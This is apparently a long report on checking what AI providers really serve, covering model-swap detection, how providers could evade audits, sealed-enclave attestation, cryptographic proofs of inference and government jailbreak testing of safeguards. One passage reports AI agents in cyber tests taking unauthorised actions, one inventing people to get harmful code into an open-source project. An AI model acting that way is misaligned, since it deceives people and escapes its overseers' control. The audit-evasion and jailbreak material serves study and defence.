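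In a made-up example, a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference answers "yes" 80% of the time but the service only 60%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An answer from the reference matches one from the service with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service also answered "yes" 80% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the MMD would be zero.

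Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, which means storing the parameters with less precision to make the model cheaper to run. Others were watermarked, which means adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test's median detection rate was 77.4%. It also detected small amounts of extra training more than half the time. When they swapped in a different model, the test detected the change every time, except for swaps between Llama models, which it detected about three times in four.

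### What the test found in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, each offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes Llama's parameters, so the researchers could run genuine copies. They used a stricter 1% threshold, compared each endpoint with a full-precision and a half-precision copy, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

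They flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed on every model, and Anyscale passed on the one it was tested on. (The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.) Providers have had two years to change their systems since then, so the results don't show how any of these services perform today.

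A flag shows that the answers follow a different pattern, but it doesn't prove cheating. The cause could be quantization, a software bug or a setting that the provider handles differently. The size of the difference can still be informative. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was.

### How a provider could get past the test

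Gao and colleagues assumed that the provider wasn't trying to hide a model substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered providers that are. The simplest way to hide one is to send only a random subset of requests to the cheaper model. When they mixed quantized answers from a large Llama model with genuine ones, the two-sample test did no better than chance once the quantized share fell to 20%.

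A mixture of models is hard to detect because the MMD shrinks faster than the share of requests sent to the other model. If a random fraction ε of requests goes to another model A, the MMD between the reference and the service is ε² times the MMD between the reference and A. At 20%, the MMD is 4% of what it would be if every request went to A. At 0.03%, the share affected by Anthropic's hidden limit, it is about one part in 11 million.

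Cai and colleagues detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time when the model was small, even though every request went to that version. This is hard to reconcile with the much better results Gao and colleagues reported from a similar setup. Cai and colleagues used the shuffling method, which can make the test less sensitive, but that may not explain the whole difference.

They also examined several other ways to identify a model:

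| Method | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It usually names its family and developer, but gives reliable details of its size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt can make it claim to be another model. |
| Train a classifier to recognise its style | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, at telling a quantized model from the original. |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test, and its quantized version 77.84%. |
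| Turn off the randomness and compare exact answers | Answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, because hardware and software differ. |
| Compare log probabilities, which show how likely the model thought each token was | The strongest software method, but it needs a reference copy and an API that reveals the numbers. |

A provider can defeat the last method by withholding the numbers. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic's didn't return any.

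A provider could also learn to recognise tests. Auditors tend to use public benchmarks, repeat their prompts and ask odd questions such as "What model are you?" The provider can send requests that look like these to the genuine model and all others to a cheaper one. Testers can use private prompts that resemble ordinary work, which makes the tests harder to recognise, but they can't confirm that the provider was fooled.

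### Newer fingerprints

More recent methods try to learn more from each request. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, a tool that estimates how many requests an audit will need, what fraction of requests a service sends to another model, and which model that is. At the smallest sample size, IRIS scored about 0.99 at distinguishing services that had swapped models from honest ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The MMD test failed completely at that size. An existing type of classifier did as well as IRIS on this task, so IRIS mainly adds the estimates of how many requests an audit needs and what fraction go to another model.

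*AgentProv* (2026) fingerprints models that use software tools by recording how often a model picks each tool in a fixed set of situations. It compares fingerprints using the same sum as in the yes/no example above, with tools in place of the two answers. With enough samples, it can detect any difference in these frequencies. This could be useful for coding agents, where a change in behaviour may not show up in the wording of an answer.

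*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies resellers, called relays, that pass requests on to other companies' models. It builds reference fingerprints for 16 models, including closed Claude and GPT models, and tests whether a relay has replaced the claimed model completely or mixed it with others.

Testers can also compare a service with its own past behavior. Gao and colleagues suggest using answers collected earlier from the same API as the reference sample. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes another method, B3IT, which uses inputs chosen for each model to check for changes over time. These checks work on closed models and would be a good way to catch a company that changed its service after launch. They would have missed the hidden limit in Fable 5, because it was there from the first day and would have been part of the baseline.

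### Looking for a limit that affects 0.03% of requests

Suppose nobody had read page 13, and a tester set out to find the limit by sending Fable 5 random requests typical of its ordinary traffic. If each request has a 0.03% chance of triggering the limit, the chance of triggering it at least once in n requests is:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, n has to be 9,985, or about 10,000. With 1,000 requests the chance is only 26%.

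A company or university could afford 10,000 requests, but on average only three would trigger the limit, and the tester would still have to recognise them. A tester who spots a weakened answer only half the time would need about 20,000 requests. False alarms are a bigger problem, because every model sometimes gives a poor answer for no special reason. If the tester wrongly suspects 1% of normal answers, 10,000 requests would produce about 100 false suspicions alongside the three real cases.

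The calculation also assumes that the tester's requests resemble overall traffic. Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than one organisation in a thousand, so a hospital or a law firm could send millions of requests without triggering the limit.

A tester who suspects a particular subject can do far better by asking about it. The table shows how many requests are needed for a 95% chance of triggering the limit at least once, depending on how often the classifier flags the tester's requests:

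| Share of the tester's requests that trigger the limit | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (random traffic) | 9,985 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5 |

Someone who asked Fable 5 for help with a pretraining pipeline might well have triggered the limit within an afternoon. They would then have had to show that the answers were worse than they should have been. Suppose the unrestricted model solves 80% of a set of hard engineering tasks and the limited one solves 60%. By a standard calculation, a tester would need to run about 80 tasks on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The experiment is modest, but it requires access to the unrestricted model.

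### Why closed models are harder to check

Every test of identity compares a service with something the tester already trusts. Anyone can download Llama's parameters from Meta, but outside testers can't get Fable 5's, so any reference answers have to come from Anthropic or a cloud partner running the model for it. A tester can use answers from Anthropic's own API to check a reseller, as the work on relays does, but using them to check Anthropic would only show that the company's service matches itself.

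Two commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* discussed the same problem from the attacker's side. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern of weakened answers within hours and treat them like ordinary refusals. The other doubted this, because someone who has never seen the full model help with AI research has nothing to compare the weakened version with. The second seems closer to the truth. Without the 80% figure, a 60% success rate might mean that Fable 5 isn't very good at building training systems.

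As a partial substitute, a Glasswing partner with access to Mythos 5 could run the same tasks on it and Fable 5, provided that Anthropic hadn't put the limit on Mythos 5 too. Someone without that access could compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. It would be suspicious if Fable 5 did better on most programming but worse on model training. They could also present the same engineering problem as part of a language model and as part of a weather simulation, and compare the quality of the answers. None of these tests would be conclusive. In the last one, for example, the two versions of the problem might differ in difficulty, or the classifier might flag both. But the results could still give an outsider good grounds to question the company directly.

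The choice of prompts is a separate weakness, and it would remain even with a perfect reference copy. In formal terms, Gao and colleagues test whether

π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(x) is the probability that the tester sends that prompt. P and Q give the chance of each answer from the reference and from the service. If the tester never sends a prompt, π(x) is zero and both sides are zero, whatever the service would have done with it. Their Wikipedia snippets say nothing about building language models, so Fable 5 could have passed the test with the hidden limit fully in place. The result would have been correct for those prompts and useless for finding the limit.

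Targeted prompts help only if the tester guesses the right subject, and a service could select by user instead. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could apply hidden changes only to members of one political party, or to a single person. A tester who wasn't targeted would see nothing wrong, however many requests they sent. The company could also introduce and remove such a change quickly.

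Forethought also argues that the limit conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. According to the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. Training a model to be honest doesn't stop the company from overriding that training when the model is in use. Forethought wants companies to promise not to weaken or alter answers through undisclosed interventions, so that employees who discover one have a clear reason to speak out. It also wants the published rules for a model's behaviour to cover the whole deployed system.

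Such a promise would still depend on the company's word or on a whistleblower. Forethought describes the protection as "rather weak". Cai and colleagues concluded that no existing software method lets users reliably catch a determined provider, and they considered attestation more promising (see the next section).

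## Attestable Audits: proving what runs on a company's servers

An outside test shows how a service treated the tester's requests on the day of the test. The company could have served other customers a different version that day or changed the system afterward. Statistical identity tests reduce this doubt but can't remove it. With attestation, the evidence comes from the computer that runs the model.

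In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) worked out how to use attestation for safety tests. A company won't hand its model's parameters to an auditor, and an auditor who hands over the test questions gives the company a chance to train on them. Their design keeps both the parameters and the questions secret while still allowing the two sides to publish a result that outsiders can check.

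### How a sealed audit works

The design needs an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a sealed area of a processor. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out every other program on the machine, including the owner's operating system.

It also needs hashes, which are short fingerprints that a standard formula computes from files. Changing a single number in a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

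When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the list of hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract. The signed list is called the attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public key and compare the hashes with those of the published program. The enclave also creates a new encryption key and includes it in the attestation, so people can send files that only this enclave can open.

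From audit to answer, the process has five steps:

1. The company sends its model and the auditor sends the test program and questions, all encrypted. Neither can read the other's files.
2. The enclave hashes what it has received, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
3. The chip signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
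4. To serve customers, the company starts another enclave and loads the model into it. This enclave fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the model and stops if the hashes differ.
5. A user sends an encrypted request and gets back an answer with a new signed statement, which links the model's hash, the request, the answer and the audit score. The user's software checks the signature and looks up the hash in the log.

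If the last check succeeds, the model that answered has exactly the same weights as the one the auditor tested. So the company can't have shown the auditor a good model and served the customer a cheaper one, or loaded the wrong version by mistake. A user who gets a harmful answer can keep the signed statement and show it to a regulator.

If a model is too big for the audit enclave, another enclave can first quantize it and sign a statement that the smaller version came from the original. The company may then serve the original based on the smaller version's audit. This optional step gives a weaker guarantee, because the signature proves where the smaller version came from but not that the two behave alike.

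### What the prototype ran and what it cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, using a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat (real user messages, including jailbreak attempts). For comparison, they also ran the same copy on four ordinary processor cores and the full 16-bit model on a graphics chip (GPU).

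| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score, higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Sealing the processor slowed it by only about 10%. The price more than doubled because the enclave needed a larger rented machine. Most of the expense comes from doing without a GPU. By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ratio between an ordinary processor and the GPU.)

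Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, support enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues think a finished system using them could cost as little as five times the normal price, but they hadn't built one. They also noted in 2025 that such an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, which rules out models too large to fit on one GPU.

None of the three benchmarks measures how well safeguards withstand a determined attack, which matters most for a guardrailed version. An auditor could run an automated attack program in the enclave, since the test can be any program that runs unattended. Human red-teamers invent new tricks as they go, so their work is much harder to package as a fixed file with a hash.

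### Proving an answer with mathematics

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The company publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's parameters. It then sends an answer with a proof that those parameters produced it from a given input. To make the proof, the company turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. The checker tests random combinations of the equations. A false step would make nearly all of these combinations fail, so a false proof has practically no chance of passing. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the parameters.

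In 2025, cryptographic proofs of inference took too long to generate to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. It also gives an estimate for another system, zkLLM, of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for one inference on a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method produces a commitment in under 6 milliseconds, but its guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it relies on an assumption about how models behave.

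On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

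According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At its average rate, FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number. Anthropic suggests that independent evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets.

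The proofs cover much less than a normal conversation, though. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Solberg (2026), who presents a competing system in *Sable*, notes that by default each proof checks only one token of the answer. An optional mode checks every token, but by a looser standard.

The arithmetic is a bigger problem because models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. An exact proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so FlashProve uses a version of Maverick that works in whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic scored 192 replies generated in the normal way and found that none matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every position. A company would have to serve the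 whole-number version or rely on the looser check, which doesn't establish how the text was generated.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers a whole reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choice of words and where the answer stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, takes 92.5 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request cost about 6.4 cents to prove. At launch, Anthropic charged about 4 cents to process that much input with Fable 5, which is presumably a far larger model and would cost more to prove. Sable is also unsuitable for a model like Fable because it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's parameters.

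Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the whole-number version by checking a random sample of the normal calculation and allowing for rounding. (Song is an independent researcher, despite the name of the system.) If a fraction f of the work is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is:

(1 − f)ᵏ

Song assumes that a dishonest company can retry enormously many times until a sample misses the work it did wrongly, so the chance of any one sample missing it has to be tiny. Catching a company that does half the work wrongly takes 105 checks in each of three groups, and catching one that does a tenth wrongly takes 691 in each. By default, the system accepts a company that does just under half the work wrongly.

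That may be enough to catch a company that saves money by running a smaller model, but it is a poor way to look for a hidden restriction. A steering vector, one of the methods Anthropic listed for the hidden limit in Fable 5, changes only a small part of the calculation, so a model using one would probably pass. An exact proof would fail whenever the steering changed a token that the proof covers.

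### What the fingerprint has to include

A proof about the model alone can't distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says their parameters are identical, which means their hashes are too, and a valid proof for one would also be valid for the other. To cover the restriction, the fingerprint has to include the rest of the deployment:

| What goes into the fingerprint | What the company could do if it were left out |
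|---|---|
| System prompt | Add instructions that loosen or tighten the restrictions |
| Classifiers and their cut-offs | Switch a classifier off, or set it so that it rarely blocks anything |
| Routing rules and the fallback model | Let some traffic skip the classifiers, or send flagged requests to a stronger model |
| Rules and list for exempt accounts | Lift the safeguards for anyone it likes |
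| Code that alters the model as it runs | Add a steering vector for chosen subjects |

Attestation can cover the model, its hidden prompts and its external classifiers, because the chip signs a statement of whatever the enclave loads. But the classifiers have to run inside an attested enclave. If one runs on an ordinary server in front of the enclave, the company can turn it off without changing the signed statement. Cryptographic proofs cover less so far. Song's design includes hidden prompts in the commitment but covers external classifiers only if the company commits to each as a separate model.

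The list of exempt accounts is awkward to include in the fingerprint because it changes every time a customer passes vetting. A company could instead include the rule for exempting accounts. For example, the enclave could lift the biology safeguards only for accounts with a valid digital certificate, and the company could record each certificate in a public log without naming the holder. Outsiders could then count the exemptions, but they still couldn't judge how well the company vets customers.

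Even a complete fingerprint shows only that the software hasn't changed since the audit. If the hidden limit in Fable 5 had been there during the audit, every later check would have succeeded. An attestation also covers only the enclave that produced it, so it can't rule out that the company is running another copy elsewhere with the safeguards off.

### What happens when the classifiers change

Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of its launch. Every new or retrained classifier changes the fingerprint, so the old audit no longer applies.

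A changed hash makes an audit's findings lapse automatically, which is useful in one way. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which can happen within days or weeks. But a company that discovers a serious jailbreak shouldn't have to leave it unfixed while it waits for an auditor.

A sensible compromise would be a separate hash for each part, so users could see when a classifier has changed but the model hasn't. The company could fix the problem at once and rerun the automated tests afterwards. Rerunning them on the prototype's hardware would be impractical, since a test the size of 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts, with 500 tokens per answer, would take about three weeks even with the small Llama model, compared with under five hours on the GPU. Human testing would lag behind the fix on any hardware, since Trajectory Labs needed five days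 just to adapt an existing method to a new version of the safeguards.

### Trust in the chip maker, and secrecy

Attestation requires trusting the chip maker instead of the AI company. In the prototype, the chip maker is Amazon, which also runs the servers. Song objects that attestation then depends entirely on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

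Schnabl and colleagues reply that an auditor can repeat the audit on chips from several makers and let users decide which to trust. This makes a false result harder to fake, but it weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one chip could expose the model and the test questions. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, some of them physical. The main defence is that the attestation identifies the enclave's software, so users can reject versions with known flaws.

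Companies may also object that publishing their safeguards would help attackers, who could practise on a copy of the classifier. The design requires the enclave's basic program to be public, but the company can load a classifier encrypted, as it does the model, and publish only the hash. A hash reveals nothing useful about a file of that size. Publishing the hash of a short customer list is riskier, because someone could hash likely names until one matched, so the company would have to mix in random data first.

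Because the classifier is secret, the public can't judge its quality from the hash. Someone independent has to examine the classifier in confidence and vouch for that hash. Ticong makes a similar point about FlashProve, where customers need to get the model's fingerprint from a trusted party other than the service they are checking.

### Whether customers can use any of this

Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial Claude services, and Ticong reports that the published code is an unmaintained research project. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says other laboratories have no plans to use it either.

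Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* also presents research on using attested hardware to protect model parameters and users' data. The same kind of hardware could support signed statements about safeguards, but a company can protect its data without telling customers which classifiers are running. Private Cloud Compute, the cloud system Apple already runs for AI requests, is closer to what customers would need because outsiders can inspect its software. Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their design to that of Apple's system.

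## Government institutes testing safeguards

Attestation can show that a classifier hasn't changed since someone examined it, but not how well it resists attack. Two government bodies test that resistance with the companies' cooperation. Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to AISI's list of its own work, the two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, their institutes had together examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI was also involved in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, covered in the next section.

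### Tests with the safeguards off

The institutes run capability tests and safeguard tests. Capability tests measure how much harm a model could help someone do, so testers use a version with its safeguards switched off. In safeguard tests, they leave the safeguards on and measure how hard they are to defeat. Only safeguard tests provide evidence about the protection on the public version, though people reading a headline can easily confuse the two.

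On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, and that a typical run by the newer one took about 15 hours and cost $168. Both ran without safeguards, so the result shows what OpenAI's safeguards have to prevent, but not whether they can prevent it. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help. That is probably true, but this test can't confirm it.

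Switching the safeguards off for testing also creates risks. In an earlier round of cyber tests, AISI gave AI agents internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in all but two of them. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the volunteer who reviews changes. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, but that Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations.

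### What access the institutes get

The fullest public description of a safeguard test comes from a company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how both institutes attacked early versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They started before release and carried on afterwards. Anthropic gave them far more than a customer gets:

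- They had several versions of the model, from one with no protection to one with every safeguard on. Testers could therefore compare what they got past the safeguards with what the unprotected model would have answered.
- They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, where a customer sees only whether the service blocked a request.
- They had internal documents on the design of the safeguards, the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and the exact requests it wanted to block.
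- They talked to Anthropic's engineers often, and daily at critical stages.

This is gray-box access, plus access to documents and staff. Few real attackers would have this much access, so a bypass that depends on it may overstate the danger to the public. A failed attack with this access is also more informative than a failed attack from an ordinary account.

After the institutes found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not just that jailbreak. Changes of that size are much easier to make before launch, when no customers depend on the system.

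Anthropic mentions an agreement with each institute but doesn't say who may publish the findings. In practice, the findings reach the public in three ways. The company may put them in its system card, where it decides how prominent to make them. Simula's complaint about the Mythos 5 card cited an AISI finding that Anthropic left out of the summary. AISI also publishes posts about named models, though its 2026 posts of this kind mostly cover capabilities or how agents behave. Finally, AISI publishes collected results without naming the systems.

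### Turning "robust" into a testable claim

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for turning a vague claim like "our safeguards are robust" into one that evidence can contradict. The right-hand column below applies these steps to the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, with requirements invented for illustration.

| Step | What AISI asks of the developer | Invented example |
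|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Say what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and under what assumptions | A skilled attacker with an ordinary API account can't find one method that yields working exploits for many programs within 40 hours |
| Describe the safeguards | List the measures that block harmful use, those that keep attackers out, and those that keep the rest effective over time | Trained refusals and classifiers; account checks; monitoring and retraining |
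| Gather evidence | Use red-teaming, fixed sets of requests or automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or review the results | Three outside teams each spend 40 hours attacking the version customers get |
| Plan further tests | Reassess regularly, since new jailbreaks appear | Repeat the test every three months and after any change to a classifier |
| Decide | Argue in writing that the evidence meets the requirement and will go on doing so, and show the argument to outsiders | Withdraw the claim if any team succeeds |

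The first row matters most, because once the developer has named an attacker, a time limit and a result, anyone can see what a failure would look like. Anthropic expects its safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which specifies the attacker and roughly how long the safeguards should last. A tester would still need to know how many days "several" means and what counts as getting through.

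AISI suggests deriving the requirement from the company's own safety framework or usage policy. That keeps the exercise practical, but a company could set itself an easy target and truthfully report meeting it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, is about this gap. It observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. Two companies could therefore follow AISI's five steps correctly and produce results that can't be compared.

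In May 2025, AISI followed the principles with a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as a way to get from test results to a decision. To show whether a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find is acceptable, the developer has to argue from that result to how many people would find one, what they could do with the model's answers, and how soon the company would notice.

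### The baseline from December 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's safeguards team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

AISI calls a jailbreak universal only if it works across a range of malicious requests and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Davies (2025), who works on AISI's jailbreak research, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team looks for a repeatable method that would carry someone through a harmful project needing many exchanges with the model, rather than a way to make the model be rude once. A single harmful answer wouldn't meet this standard, though a newspaper might report it as a failure.

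The safeguards got harder to beat. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

That figure covers one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, turned it into a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound like the general pace of progress. AISI's other comparisons show how uneven that progress was:

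| What AISI compared | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes; more than 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different companies | About 30 minutes; about 5 hours |
| The same system, biological misuse and other harmful subjects | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes |

The times in the last two rows come from Davies's talk. They show that changing the subject on a single model changed the time about 30-fold, nearly as much as in the headline comparison. Companies build some classifiers for one subject only, and a subject is easier to block when few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it. AISI also found malicious requests that some models answered without any jailbreak. Readers told that a model took hours to jailbreak therefore need to know which subject the testers were asking about.

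Open-weight models were among the easiest to break, and their makers can't fix weaknesses in copies people already have.

AISI also examined whether more capable models resist attack better. It compared models' resistance to attacks in a public competition run with Gray Swan with their scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with differences in ability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies describes the trend as slightly positive and far too small to explain a 40-fold change, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. Because that effort varies widely between companies, the comparison can't show what would happen if one company improved a model's ability and changed nothing else. Still, the weak correlation is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score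 as a sign of strong safeguards.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so somebody will eventually offer the same ability with weaker protection. Good safeguards on the leading models delay that point. AISI calls the time gained an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can fix software or governments can prepare. On this view, whether a bypass takes minutes or hours matters a great deal, even if every system can eventually be bypassed.

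### Results from 2026

AISI briefly tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, but didn't complete one. This result is hard to compare with the 2025 times, which measure the hours to a finished jailbreak. The new safeguards may have been tougher than any AISI had tested before, or the testers may have run out of time. The result does make Anthropic's bug bounty look less reassuring, because specialists made progress in a short test towards a universal jailbreak, which the bounty's participants hadn't found in over 1,000 hours.

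In May, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. In October, it assessed leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, a safeguard that doesn't depend on a company's servers. For open-weight models that predict the behaviour of proteins, AISI found that this removed dangerous abilities without doing much damage to useful ones. The protection may not survive if someone downloads the model and trains it further.

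A November case study by AISI examines how tests of monitors, systems that check what AI agents are doing, can mislead. According to AISI's summary, the choice of attack strategy in an evaluation can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. The same must apply to classifiers, since surviving a badly chosen attack is very little evidence that a safeguard works.

Work outside the two institutes also suggests that safeguards don't improve steadily from one release to the next. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that Fable 5.1, the newest of three Claude models, was the least robust on the tests all three faced. However, Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two.

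### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers send 300 harmful requests and the safeguards stop all of them. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each request gets through with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

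(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials the formula gives 1%, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Successes it would allow in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
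| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 6,700 | 0.045% | about 450 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The third row matches the number of failed submissions in the private competition on Fable 5, and the fourth roughly matches the number of prompts that 10a Labs sent to Fable 5.1. Both results would be strong if taken at face value.

Neither supports a bound like this, because the formula assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. That is reasonable for a factory checking light bulbs, but attackers search for weak points. If a safeguard fails on one wording in a million, a random test of 300 wordings will miss the flaw 99.97% of the time. An attacker who finds that wording will use it repeatedly, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. If the attacker posts it online, the same is true for everyone who reads the post and uses the wording,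 until the company fixes the flaw.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can get through by trying many times. If a safeguard's true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of passing a 300-trial test without a single failure. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

The trials in a real test aren't independent either. One team's 6,700 prompts reflect that team's ideas, so if the first hundred fail for a particular reason, many of the others will probably fail for it too. The effective number of trials could be much smaller than 6,700.

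Davies says that over two years of testing, his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he thinks the problem is far from solved. Because attackers keep improving, there may be no fixed failure rate to bound.

Measuring the time to a jailbreak handles this better because testers can adapt as they go, as a real attacker would. Davies still calls it a "pretty rough metric". The time depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and no formula converts hours into a failure rate. Failure to find a jailbreak is also stronger evidence when the testers have a good record. AISI had broken every system it tested up to December 2025, so if the same team failed to break a system in, say, 70 hours, that would be much stronger evidence that its safeguards work than if the system had blocked 300 prompts.

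### Access that depends on goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, but note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Anthropic describes its work with CAISI as voluntary too.

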